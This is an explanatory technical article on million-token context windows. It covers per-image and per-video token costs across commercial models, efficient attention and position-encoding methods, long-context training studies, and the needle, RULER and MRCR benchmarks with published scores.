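Sound adds a fixed number of tokens per second to the product of the last two. Google charges 25 tokens for each second of audio in Gemini 3 and 4, whatever the resolution setting. A video frame costs 70 tokens on the default, low and medium settings and 280 on high. Google's *Video understanding* states that the service takes one frame a second by default, which gives these totals for a window of 1,048,576 tokens:

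| Resolution setting | Tokens per frame | Silent video | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, low or medium | 70 | 4.2 hours | 3.1 hours |
| High | 280 | 62 minutes | 57 minutes |

Google advertises up to three hours of video at low resolution and one hour at high, which agrees with this arithmetic. The same page still lists older rates of 66 or 258 tokens per frame and 32 per second of audio, or about 100 or 300 tokens a second in total. At those rates, three hours at low resolution or one hour at high would slightly exceed the window.

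Lowering the frame rate helps less and less once sound is included, because audio alone would fill the window after 11.7 hours. At 70 tokens a frame, the window holds 47 minutes of video at five frames a second, 4.9 hours at one frame every two seconds, and 9.1 hours at one frame every ten seconds. At the slowest of these rates, sound takes up more than three-quarters of the tokens.

Users of GPT-6 Astra and Claude must send still images instead of video, and each image takes far more tokens than one of Gemini's video frames. A 1280 by 720 frame takes 1,104 tokens in GPT-6 Astra and 1,196 in Claude Fable 5.2. At one frame a second, GPT-6 Astra's input is full after about 14 minutes. The low setting reduces this to 173 tokens a frame, which would leave room for 89 minutes, but OpenAI accepts at most 1,500 images in a request, which limits the video to 25 minutes. Claude's cap limits it to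 ten minutes.

Alibaba's current Qwen models take video directly. Alibaba Cloud allows videos of up to two hours for its recommended models, which have million-token windows. A two-hour video can therefore use at most 139 tokens per second on average, but a single 1280 by 720 frame would take about 920 under the company's image rule. To fit the video into the window, the service must shrink the frames, merge them or leave most of them out.

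### What a smaller picture or fewer frames lose

When a service shrinks a picture, the smallest details disappear first. In Anthropic's example, current Claude models reduce a screenshot of 3840 by 2160 pixels to 2576 by 1449, and models before Claude 4.7 reduced it to 1456 by 819. A letter 12 pixels high in the original becomes 8 pixels high with a current model and less than 5 with an older one.

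Ordinary documents may lose little quality even at a low token budget. Google reports that quality on PDFs typically stops improving at the medium setting of 560 tokens a page, and that the high setting rarely improves the reading of text in standard documents. Under the open-model formula, a page takes 560 tokens at only 75 dots per inch, where small letters are about five pixels high. Either Gemini fits more detail into each visual token than that formula assumes, or standard documents need less resolution than people tend to use. It isn't clear from Google's advice which is true. The advice also doesn't cover footnotes in tiny type, maps or technical drawings. For images in general, Google recommends the high setting.

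Cropping an image can save tokens without blurring the part that is kept. In GPT-6 Astra, a quarter of the 12-megapixel photo, 2000 by 1500 pixels, takes 3,554 tokens at full sharpness. The whole photo takes about as many on the "high" setting, which discards nearly four-fifths of the pixels. But the user has to know which quarter matters, and Anthropic warns against cropping out visual context just to enlarge the text.

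A low frame rate can miss whole events. If the service takes f frames a second at regular intervals, an event that is visible for d seconds appears in at least one frame with probability d × f, up to a maximum of 1. One frame a second therefore captures a gesture that lasts a fifth of a second 20 percent of the time. Five frames a second always captures it but, at 70 tokens a frame, uses almost four times as many tokens, including those for sound. A lecture in which the slide changes every two minutes loses nothing at one frame a second and very little at one frame every ten seconds.

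Google's newer models can also process video in a mode Google calls agentic, in which the model first looks at a transcript or a few frames, then loads only the stretches it needs, at a frame rate and resolution that suit the question. According to the September 2026 version of Google's *Video understanding*, this mode used up to 88 percent fewer tokens on long videos than a fixed rate of one frame a second, and its quality was about 7 percent higher. Since the model did better with fewer tokens, some of what the fixed rate loaded was of no use, and some of what the question needed was missing. Google's *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* lists finding moments shorter than a second and precise counting among the gains, and both tasks depend on what happens between frames sampled a second apart. The 7 percent figure does not show how much of the gain came from frame rate,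 resolution or a less crowded window.

The saving from agentic viewing depends on the resolution assumed for fixed sampling. In Google's example, a one-hour lecture takes about 1.08 million tokens with fixed sampling and about 108,000 with agentic viewing, a reduction of 90 percent. The fixed-sampling figure assumes high resolution, at 300 tokens a second, and would not fit in a window of 1,048,576 tokens. At the default resolution, fixed sampling takes about 360,000 tokens, so the saving is 70 percent.

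### The same million tokens in different models

Suppose a lawyer has a folder of 250 pages scanned at 150 dots per inch and 50 phone photos of 12 megapixels each. In GPT-6 Astra, the folder takes about 1,350,000 tokens at the default setting, far more than the input limit, but under 800,000 with the photos on "high", which fits. In Claude Fable 5.2, it takes about 946,000, which fits but leaves only 54,000 tokens for the question, the reasoning and the answer. The lawyer must also shrink the photos first, because Anthropic applies a stricter size limit to requests with more than 20 images and rejects any image that exceeds it. Anthropic advises keeping both sides to 3,000 pixels or less. In Alibaba's million-token Qwen models, the folder would take about 1,124,000 tokens at full size and would not fit. In Gemini 4, it takes 336,000 with everything sent as images, about a third of the window.

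Gemini leaves the most room in this example because it uses fewer tokens for each picture. It would take reading tests, not token counts, to determine whether it reads the 250 pages as well as a model that uses two and a half times as many tokens on each.

Visual token counts also complicate comparisons between models. According to *MMLONGBENCH*, some earlier tests measured input length only by the number of images, so their results are hard to compare with results measured in tokens. Wang and colleagues counted text and visual tokens together under one rule for all 46 models they tested. This rule gives every model the same material, but the number of tokens a model actually processes still depends on how it divides up images. *MMLongEmbed* reports that some inputs exceeded a model's window because of its visual tokenization. When an input was too long, Wang and colleagues cut out the middle,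 so a model that uses more tokens per image could receive less of the document than others.

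## How is a model made to accept a million tokens?

A developer who wants a million-token window faces three obstacles. Full attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the input length, and the model has to keep the keys and values of the whole input in memory. The position encoding has to work at distances longer than any in training. Very few training documents are close to a million tokens long. More efficient attention and a stretched position encoding are enough to make a service accept the input, but how well the model uses it depends heavily on training.

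### The cost of full attention

Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, give the number of arithmetic operations that full attention needs in one layer as

operations = 2 × H × d × N²

where N is the number of tokens, H is the number of query heads (the sets of attention weights that a layer computes side by side) and d is the length of each head's vectors. An input ten times as long therefore takes a hundred times the work. Their test model, from the Chinese company MiniMax, has 41 layers, 64 query heads and vectors of 128 numbers, which gives these figures:

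| Input length (tokens) | Token pairs per head and layer | Operations per layer | Memory for keys and values, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 164 trillion | 8.4 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 16,400 trillion | 84 GB |

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports 390 trillion operations a second per processor while training a large model. At that speed, one processor would need about 17 seconds to compute attention over 100,000 tokens and 29 minutes for a million. Real services divide the work among many processors, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

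Memory use grows only in proportion to the input, but memory is often the tighter limit. The model stores every token's keys and values so that it does not have to recompute them for each token of the answer. At a million tokens, the test model's keys and values would take up 84 GB, more than the 80 GB of memory on an Nvidia H100, a common AI processor, before counting the model's weights. Under full attention, the processor also has to read all 84 GB again for every token it writes. The total would be 1.3 terabytes if each group of 16 query heads did not share one set of keys and values.

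A visual token takes as much memory and attention computation as a text token. If every scanned page in a document uses three times as many tokens as its text would, the document needs three times the memory and nine times the attention computation.

### Sparse attention in MiniMax M3

Sparse attention lets each token attend to a small selection of the earlier tokens. MiniMax M3, an open model released on 1 June 2026, has a million-token window and accepts images and video. According to the survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), M3 uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers.

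The method divides the input into blocks of 128 tokens. For each token, a small additional set of queries and keys, called the index, scores all the earlier tokens, and each block takes the highest score among its tokens. The model picks 16 blocks, always including the one that contains the current token, and runs ordinary attention over those 2,048 tokens. In the test model, each of four groups of heads in every layer chooses its own blocks, so the model as a whole can draw on many more than 2,048 tokens.

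The index needs its own training because picking the top 16 blocks is an all-or-nothing step that the usual training signal cannot pass through. Lai and colleagues train the index to imitate the attention weights of the main calculation. The model uses full attention at the start of training, while the index is still poor.

The saving is large but limited, because the index still scores every earlier token. If the index vectors also have 128 numbers, the formula of Lai and colleagues gives 512 N² + 67,000,000 N operations per layer, compared with 16,384 N² for full attention. The saving is about 14-fold at 100,000 tokens and 28.4-fold at 1,048,576, which matches their published figure. At that length the index accounts for almost nine-tenths of the remaining work, and the saving could never exceed 32-fold however long the input.

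The measured speedup was smaller than the reduction in operations. On Nvidia H800 processors with a million tokens, the test model read its input 14.2 times as fast as the full-attention version and wrote its answer 7.6 times as fast. MiniMax's launch announcement lists speedups for M3 of more than 9 times for reading and more than 15 times for writing, but these are relative to the company's previous generation of models.

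The evidence on quality comes from much shorter inputs. Lai and colleagues converted a full-attention model to sparse attention, trained it further on long inputs and compared the two versions at 128,000 tokens. The sparse version scored 72.1 on *RULER*, against 72.0 for full attention, and 45.9 against 46.5 on HELMET, another set of long-input tests. It did better at learning from examples in the input but 2.1 points worse on HELMET's retrieval tasks, a gap that Lai and colleagues list as future work. They publish no comparison at a million tokens, where each selection covers only 0.2 percent of the input.

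Sparse attention also does little to reduce memory use. A later token may select any block, so the model has to keep the keys and values of all of them.

### Linear attention in GLM-5.3-Flash

Linear attention replaces the growing store of keys and values with a table of fixed size. In its simplest form, the model updates a table S at each token and reads from it with the query:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ, output = qₜᵀSₜ

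Multiplying this out gives Σ (qₜ·kᵢ) vᵢ, a weighted sum of values like the one in ordinary attention, except that the weights are the raw scores. Ordinary attention turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, so it needs each score separately and cannot merge the past into one table. Linear attention can, so processing the millionth token takes no more computation than the thousandth. It is less precise, though, because a table of 128 by 128 numbers cannot hold a million separate facts, and older entries blur together.

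GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, combines the two methods. It reads text, images and video, and gen-ai.news' *Z.ai Releases GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) gives its window as 1,048,576 tokens. Of its 45 layers, 34 use a form of linear attention and 11 use sparse attention, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. The linear layers track what is nearby, and the sparse layers fetch particular items from far back. Z.ai also merged every four of the index's keys into one to reduce the computing resources the index needs.

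According to Z.ai's documentation page *GLM-5.3-Flash*, the company's GLM-5.3 model needs 3.0 times as much attention computation as GLM-5.3-Flash and 4.4 times as much memory for keys and values. Most of the memory saving comes from having fewer layers with a store that grows with the input. If only 11 of the 45 layers have one, the average memory per layer falls about 4.1-fold. Z.ai also claims that the design preserves quality on long inputs, but the scores it quotes for the model are for coding and office tasks. One host, Featherless, offers the model with a 256,000-token window, a quarter of what Z.ai advertises.

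### Rotary position encoding

Most large open models tell tokens apart by position with rotary position encoding, or RoPE. It splits each query and key vector into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point on a plane. For the token at position i, it rotates pair n by the angle i × θₙ, where

θₙ = b^(−2n/d), for n = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

The constant b is called the base, and d is again the length of the vector. Pair 0 turns by one radian per token, and each later pair turns more slowly than the one before. When the model compares the query at position i with the key at position j, the rotations affect the score only through the difference between their angles, (i − j) × θₙ, so the score depends on the distance between the two tokens and not on their absolute positions.

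Problems start when two tokens are farther apart than any in training. For example, a model might be trained on 8,000 tokens and have a pair of dimensions that turns by 0.0001 radians per token. If the query and key match in this pair before rotation, the pair contributes to the score in proportion to the cosine of the angle between them after rotation. In training that angle never exceeds 0.8 radians, which has a cosine of 0.70. At a distance of 32,000 tokens it is 3.2 radians, which has a cosine of −1.00, so a match that raised the score in training now lowers it.

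Position interpolation solves this by scaling positions down. If the model divides every position by four, a distance of 32,000 tokens becomes 8,000, and every angle stays within the trained range. But neighbouring tokens are then only a quarter of a step apart, which blurs the word order that the fast-rotating pairs encode, so developers usually train the model a little more afterwards.

Raising the base b slows some pairs more than others. Multiplying b by four leaves pair 0 unchanged and makes the slowest pair turn almost four times more slowly, so the model can still distinguish the order of neighboring words while long distances shrink. YaRN, a popular refinement, leaves the fast pairs unchanged, fully stretches the slow ones and blends the two treatments for the pairs in between.

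Images need different position numbering because a patch has a row and a column. Alibaba's Qwen vision models use multimodal RoPE, which divides the pairs among three position numbers, for time, height and width. A text token has the same value for all three, so text works as it does in ordinary RoPE. The visual tokens of an image share one time value, and their height and width values depend on their row and column. In a video, the time value rises from frame to frame.

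With this numbering, pictures also use far fewer positions than tokens. A scanned page of 55 rows and 39 columns takes up 2,145 tokens but advances the position count by only 55, because the text that follows continues from the largest number used so far. A window of 1,048,576 tokens holds 488 such pages, which would end near position 27,000. A model reading a file of scans can therefore run out of memory long before it reaches an unfamiliar position. The numbering does not reduce the amount of attention computation.

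### How Llama 4 Scout got to ten million

Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens and advertises a window of ten million, about forty times as long. In its April 2025 announcement, Meta attributed the extension to a stage it calls mid-training, with specialised long-input datasets, and to a change in the architecture.

Meta's iRoPE mixes ordinary RoPE layers with layers that have no position encoding. The latter don't use position numbers, which could be unfamiliar in long inputs, so they can match a query with a key at any distance. Meta also rescales the attention scores at inference, which could offset softmax crowding, the competition for attention weight among many tokens. To get half the weight, a single relevant token must outscore the others by about 12.5 among 262,144 tokens, rising to 16.1 among ten million. Multiplying all scores by 1.3 would make up for that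 increase in a single layer, but it would also magnify any wrong match.

Meta offered two kinds of evidence for lengths near ten million tokens, neither involving images. One was a needle test on text, and the other was the model's average error in predicting the next token over ten million tokens of code. Low error shows that the model does not break down at late positions. But a model can predict most code from the preceding few hundred lines, so low error is only weak evidence that Scout uses what came nine million tokens earlier.

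Meta's *Llama 4* also reports translation scores from what Meta describes as internal runs. In the MTOB test, a model learns to translate Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, from a book supplied in its input. For English into Kalamang, Scout scores 42.2 with half the book and 39.7 with all of it, and the larger Maverick falls from 54.0 to 50.8, even though the second half should have helped. Scores for translation from Kalamang into English hardly change.

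Meta's evidence for images covers far shorter inputs. The company trained Scout with up to 48 images at a time and reported good results with up to eight, which take up only a small part of even a 128,000-token window.

Independent results were poor at a small fraction of the advertised length. On Fiction.live's questions about long stories, Scout answered 15.6 percent correctly at 120,000 tokens, Maverick 28.1 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.6 percent, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Scout was trained on inputs more than twice that long, so the extension to ten million tokens cannot explain its low score.

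Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality on unstable early implementations, and Willison (2025) found some evidence for this in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*. When he asked Scout to summarise a long online discussion, it returned repetitive nonsense through one service and a short but coherent summary through another. Scout's later results were still weak. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Scout* lists it at 36 percent on the same family of story questions, where the best model scores 97. Epoch AI gives no input length for the 36 percent, so we can't tell from it how much Scout's result at 120,000 tokens improved.

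Hosts set their own limits at launch:

| Host | Window for Llama 4 Scout (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Groq, Fireworks | 128,000 |
| Cloudflare | 131,000 |
| Together | 328,000 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 3,500,000 |

The Cloudflare and Amazon figures come from *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent compilation of public documents, and the others from Willison. Willison also quotes a notebook in which Meta tells developers that eight H100 processors can handle up to 1.4 million tokens. Scout's weights occupy about 218 GB of the processors' combined 640 GB of memory. If keys and values fill the rest, they use about 300 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a single request of ten million tokens would need about 3 terabytes, or about 40 processors.

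### Why long distances stay undertrained

Scout's failure at 120,000 tokens fits a wider pattern of models falling short even within the length they were trained on. In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that this happens because training includes relatively few pairs of tokens that are far apart. A sequence of L tokens contains L − i pairs that are i tokens apart, so there are L − 1 neighbouring pairs but only one pair at the greatest distance. The share of pairs further apart than a fraction x of the sequence is (1 − x)², so in a full million-token sequence only one pair in a hundred is more than 900,000 tokens apart.

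Training data makes the imbalance worse because most documents are short. An and colleagues trained on 2,048-token sequences from SlimPajama, a large public collection of training text, and found that distances of 1,536 or more made up less than 5 percent of all token pairs. If every document had filled its sequence, the share would have been about 6 percent, so longer documents would help only a little. Most of the imbalance arises because any sequence has more pairs of nearby tokens than distant ones.

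To test the idea, An and colleagues trained two models of 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, one on sequences of 2,048 tokens and the other on sequences of 4,096. After every 10 billion tokens, they hid four six-digit numbers in filler and measured each model's effective length, the longest input at which it still recovered at least two of the numbers. The model trained on longer sequences reached an effective length of about 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the models by how often a given distance between tokens had occurred in training. Both reached an effective length of 1,280 once that distance had occurred about 100 billion times.

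Two small models are weak evidence for a general rule, but a second experiment supports the explanation more directly. An and colleagues took trained models and, without further training, renumbered the long distances so that they fell in the well-trained range. In a model with a 128,000-token window, for example, a distance of 100,000 became roughly 57,000. The average score of seven open models on a four-needle test rose from 67.8 to 85.7 percent. On the 13 tasks of *RULER* at 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 66.6 to 81.7 and its effective length from 64,000 to 100,000 tokens.

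Reduced softmax crowding cannot explain those gains, because renumbering leaves just as many tokens competing. The larger models evidently could already use distant text once unfamiliar distances no longer got in the way. But Llama 3.1 8B gained only three points on *RULER* and almost nothing on the tasks that require counting words across the whole input. Renumbering also gives some near and far tokens the same distance, so the model can no longer tell them apart by position.

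### Training a vision model on long documents

A modest amount of suitable training can extend the context window of a model that handles images. In *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) built MMProLong, a vision-language model from May 2026, by extending the window of the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. They raised the base of its multimodal RoPE fourfold to match the longer window and trained it on about 5 billion tokens. This took 2,900 hours of processor time, which is very little by the standards of the field.

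The training data came from a pool of more than 1.5 million PDF files. The researchers chose documents of 32 to 50 pages and turned each page into an image. Because it is hard to write questions about a whole document, they had a stronger model write a question and answer from only 8 to 15 consecutive pages, then paired the question with the full document. The stronger model had to name the section or page range it was asking about so that the question would stay clear in the longer document. Eight in ten questions asked for facts from one or several pages, and two in ten required a calculation or comparison.

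Training the model to transcribe every page lowered its average score on long documents from 50.6 to 33.2, and extra training in following instructions raised it only to 53.8, below every question-answering mix. Concentrating on documents near 128,000 tokens brought no gain over a natural spread of lengths. By An and colleagues' argument, more practice at long distances should have helped. One possible reason it didn't is that 50 pages of images advance the position count by only about 3,000. Another is that a question at the end of a document always forces the model to look back, whereas most words in ordinary text depend on their neighbours.

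For the tests at 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, the researchers kept the same questions and evidence and padded the input with unrelated documents. MMProLong received no further training for these lengths. Scores are averages over three sets of questions about documents and slides, out of 100:

| Input length (tokens) | MMProLong | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128K | 55.8 | 48.9 | 47.5 |
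| 256K | 55.1 | 38.1 | 47.4 |
| 512K | 52.5 | 19.5 | 23.5 |

With a threshold of 50 points, the training raised the effective length from between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens to at least 512,000. The comparison with Gemma 3 is less informative because Gemma 3 scored zero on the slides at 512,000 tokens, where the number of images made some models fail outright. On the other two sets, it lost only a few points.

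MMProLong still gets nearly half of the questions wrong at every length, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83.8 at 128,000 tokens. Training on long inputs kept the small model's ability from fading as the input grew, but it did little to improve its underlying reading ability. The gains carried over to other material. MMProLong's average on a needle test built from web pages rose from 20.0 to 49.4, and it improved on three sets of questions about long videos, although its training included no video.

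### What longer training windows cost

Training on longer sequences may weaken the knowledge a model can recall without a text to consult. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 750 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of books. They varied only the length of the training sequences, from 512 to 32,768 tokens, and tested the models on short questions and texts. Accuracy on knowledge and language-understanding questions peaked at a training length of about 2,048 tokens, and next-word prediction peaked at about 8,192. Performance declined beyond those lengths at every model size.

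The researchers' explanation is that a model can lower its training error either by storing a fact in its weights or by finding it in the input text. When the text contains more of the answers, there is less pressure to store them. In a control experiment that fits this account, the early gain and the later decline both disappeared when the researchers kept the sequences long but removed the distant context.

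They tested the same idea by fine-tuning Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, each with eight documents attached. Models trained with more on-topic documents later did better when given supporting documents, but worse when given misleading documents or none. This drop matters for anyone who fills a long window with unreliable material.

The peak at 2,048 tokens probably does not apply to leading models. Meta reports training Scout on about 40 trillion tokens, 4,000 times as many as Uzunoglu and colleagues used. Uzunoglu and colleagues also used tiny models, trained them only on books, and ran no test that rewarded the use of a long input. The decline may come much later or be much smaller with more data and a mixture of sequence lengths.

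MMProLong, which began as a fully trained model, showed a milder version of the trade-off. After training on long documents alone, its average on six short-input tests fell from 66.5 to 65.5. Replacing a fifth of the long documents with short examples restored that average but lowered the long-document score from 57.7 to 55.6. Wang and colleagues trained their final model on long documents alone, but they suggest a mixture with 40 percent short examples for developers who need to protect short-input performance.

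## Can models find hidden items in a million tokens of text?

Since 2024, models have been able to find a single odd sentence in a million tokens of text. Choosing the right passage from eight that all answer the same request is much harder. In the first half of 2026, leading models scored about 25 to 78 out of 100 on that task with inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. In September, Meta reported 98.1 for its Muse Spark 1.3. These scores are for text only, although the models also read images.

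### One sentence among essays

In 2023 the developer Greg Kamradt hid a sentence about San Francisco in essays by the investor Paul Graham, then asked models a question that only this sentence answered. He moved the sentence and changed the amount of essay text to see at which lengths and positions a model missed it. Other testers replaced the sentence with an invented "magic number" attached to a word.

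In its 2024 report on Gemini 1.5, Google extended the test to texts of up to ten million tokens, several times the window it sold. Gemini 1.5 Pro found more than 99 percent of the needles. But based on harder text tests, Epoch AI estimated that the September 2024 version had an effective context length of under 7,000 tokens.

Both results can be right, because the simple needle test is narrow. *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, by nrehiew, describes it as a check on whether a model can access its window at all, that is, whether the last token can draw on the first. A model trained on sequences of 4,000 tokens and sold with a million-token window would probably fail. Passing therefore shows that a model can access its advertised window, but the test would reveal nothing more about the weaknesses of most current models.

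The task is easy because the question usually repeats the words of the needle, and an exact repeat of an unusual phrase is probably the easiest kind of match for a model to find in a million tokens. Chroma, a company that makes search databases, describes the test as mostly a check of direct word matching. Suppose the needle is "The special magic number for Lisbon is 48213" and the question is "What is the special magic number for Lisbon?" The question's query vectors closely match the keys of the same rare phrase earlier in the input, and nothing in an essay about start-up companies matches them as well.

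The task gets harder when the needle and the question share no important words. If the needle is "Marta's flat looks out on the Eiffel Tower" and the question is "Who lives in Paris?", the model has to connect the tower with the city while it searches. Chroma extended the standard test with needles like this, which match the question in meaning, and with changes to the surrounding text.

### Several needles, chains and counts in RULER

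Hsieh and colleagues designed RULER, the Nvidia benchmark, so that testers could make the search harder in controlled ways, such as by adding needles with different labels. The input might give one magic number for "long-context" and another for "large-model", and the question asks for only one of them. In the hardest version, the haystack consists entirely of other needles instead of essays. Most of the question's words then match every sentence, and only the label distinguishes the right one.

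In other tasks the model has to return every needle, either all the numbers filed under one label or the numbers for several labels. Finding them all is difficult even for a model that rarely misses one. If a model finds each needle with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the others, it finds a full set of eight only 66 percent of the time. RULER gives partial credit for incomplete answers. Its scoring program checks only which of the correct answers appear in the output, so adding wrong ones doesn't lower the score.

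Simple word matching solves only the first step of variable tracking. The model can find "X1 = 12345" by matching the number, but "X2 = X1" doesn't contain the number, so the model must then search for X1. Each further link requires another search that depends on the last one. A tester can also add a second chain that differs only in its variable names and value.

RULER's two counting tasks have no needle, but they differ in how length affects them. In frequent-words extraction, the tester fills the input with coded words whose frequencies follow a fixed curve. In an input of N words, the k-th most common word appears

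k^(−α) × N / ζ(α)

times, where ζ(α) is the sum of k^(−α) over all k and the tester chooses α. If α is 2, the five most common words make up about 61, 15, 6.8, 3.8 and 2.4 percent of the input. Hsieh and colleagues treat the top word as noise and ask for the next three. In 100,000 words, the last of those three appears about 3,800 times and its nearest rival about 2,400 times. These proportions are the same at every length, so a model could often answer correctly from a sample of the text.

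Sampling parts of the text works badly in common-words extraction. The common words appear a fixed number of times, and the tester lengthens the input by adding rare words, so the common words make up a shrinking share of it. A model that skips some of the text may miss the repetitions that distinguish common words from rare ones.

Hsieh and colleagues generated 500 examples of each of 13 tasks at each of six lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. At the longer lengths, the open model Yi-34B often returned incomplete answers and failed to locate the relevant passage precisely. Larger models generally did better at these lengths, but training on longer sequences did not always raise scores.

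### Eight copies of the same request

RULER's needle tasks always include a word that distinguishes the right needle from the wrong ones, but MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) removes it. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) traces MRCR to the Gemini 1.5 report and to *Michelangelo*, a 2024 paper by Vodrahalli and colleagues. OpenAI later released the open version that most model makers now use.

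In OpenAI's MRCR test, the model reads a long conversation in which a user requests a series of short pieces of writing. Several of the requests, called needles, are identical, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the second. *OpenAI MRCR*, a documentation page for the benchmarking tool EvalScope, lists settings with two, four or eight needles and lengths from 4,000 to a million tokens. Most published comparisons use eight needles.

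An invented example with three needles shows how the test works. In a long conversation that also contains emails about leaking roofs and stories about trains, the user asks three times for a poem about otters. The replies, in order, are "Otters drift at dawn", "Otters sleep at noon" and "Otters hunt at dusk". At the end, the user asks the model to write the code Kx7 followed immediately by the second otter poem, and nothing else. The expected answer is "Kx7Otters sleep at noon".

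Searching for "otters" or "poem" matches all three poems equally well, so the model has to know their order to choose between them, even if half a million tokens separate them. The poems are also written in the model's own style, like the text around them, so none stands out the way a magic number does among essays.

The scoring program first checks that the answer begins with the code. If it doesn't, the score is 0. Otherwise the program removes the code and compares the remaining text with the correct poem:

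score = 2M / T

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. To find M, the program takes the longest run of characters that both texts share, then looks for further shared runs on either side of it. Both poems here have 20 characters, so T is 40.

| Answer | Error | M | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kx7Otters sleep at noon | none | 20 | 1.00 |
| Kx7Otters sleep at dawn | right poem, wrong last word | 17 | 0.85 |
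| Kx7Otters drift at dawn | wrong poem | 12 | 0.60 |
| Otters sleep at noon | code missing | – | 0 |

The wrong poem scores 0.60 only because the poems are so short and alike. Longer poems usually share less text. But an average MRCR score of 78 still includes partial credit for wrong passages and deductions for copying errors, so it does not mean that a model picked the right passage 78 percent of the time.

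A model that picked one of the eight passages at random and copied it perfectly would score at least 12.5 out of 100 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, scored 10.8 on inputs of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens.

### From 25 to 98

That result comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which includes Anthropic's own tests and tests of rival models by an outside group, Context Arena. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* compares Meta's models with one from OpenAI. The figures for other models come from competitors and commentators. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ*, the launch page of a company that specialises in long inputs, quotes scores for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and i-SCOOP's *SubQ by Subquadratic* reports a GPT-5.4 score from the same launch. All Things How gives the Opus 4.7 score from Anthropic's system card for that model.

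The table lists the models roughly in order of release. The scores are for inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. Subquadratic does not give the input length for its scores, but the score it quotes for Opus 4.7 matches Anthropic's at this length. A dash means that these sources do not give the setting.

| Model | MRCR score | Tester | Reasoning setting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5 | Context Arena | high | Anthropic |
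| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3 | Anthropic | up to 64,000 tokens | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.3 | – | – | Subquadratic |
| GPT-5.4 | 39 | – | – | i-SCOOP |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2 | Anthropic | – | All Things How |
| GPT-5.5 | 74 | – | – | Subquadratic |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 55.5 | Meta | extra high | Meta |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8 | – | maximum | Meta |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 98.1 | Meta | maximum | Meta |

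Muse Spark 1.3 is also the only model in Meta's comparison that scores about as well in the upper half of the window as at shorter lengths. It scored 98.5 between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and only 0.4 points lower in the upper half. Between the same two ranges, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91.5 to 73.8 and Muse Spark 1.2 from 66.3 to 55.5. With a threshold of 80, Muse Spark 1.3 passes in both ranges, while GPT-5.6 Sol's effective length on this task is somewhere above 256,000 tokens but short of the longest range.

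Differences of a few points mean little, because the testers did not all use the same conditions. For GPT-5.2 on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, Context Arena measured 63.9 and OpenAI reported 70.0. More reasoning does not reliably improve scores. On inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, Opus 4.6 scored 93.0 at its maximum effort setting and 91.9 with the 64,000-token reasoning budget, but in the longest range it scored 76.0 at maximum effort and 78.3 with the budget.

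Because tokenizers differ, a prompt that is just under a million tokens in OpenAI's version of the test can exceed a million with Claude's tokenizer. Some of the test's longest prompts therefore do not fit into the context window that Anthropic sells, so customers cannot reproduce the full test. Anthropic ran it with an internal setting that allows longer inputs, and also scored the model on only the prompts that fit. The two results were within one point of each other.

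OpenAI also corrected the test on 5 December 2025, and Anthropic and Subquadratic used the corrected version, v2. A test with two needles is far easier than one with eight, but Meta lists the test only as "MRCR", without the number of needles. GPT-5.6 Sol's score in Meta's table is almost the same as GPT-5.5's in Subquadratic's table, which suggests that Meta used the eight-needle version too.

These differences could not explain the gap between scores of 25 and 98, but they make it unwise to rank GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.6 against each other. A higher price does not guarantee a higher score. The cheaper Gemini 3 Flash scored 32.6 in the longest range, eight points more than Gemini 3 Pro.

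Muse Spark 1.3 also reads images, documents and video, but Meta's 98.1 result is for written conversation. The model must read the words in a page image before it can match them to a question, and researchers use separate tests for items hidden in images and video.

### Why Opus 4.7 scored far below Opus 4.6

Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored lower on MRCR than the previous version of Opus. The score fell from 91.9 to 59.2 on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, and from 78.3 to 32.2 in the longest range. A general loss of ability cannot explain the drop, because Opus 4.7 was stronger on many other tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, it scored 87.6 percent, up from 80.8.

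One explanation is that Opus 4.6 used more reasoning. According to *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a summary on a site for developers, Anthropic says that Opus 4.6 with its 64,000-token reasoning mode does far better than Opus 4.7 at retrieving one of many needles. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, thezvi suggests that Opus 4.6 reached its score with a very large reasoning budget that Opus 4.7 does not support.

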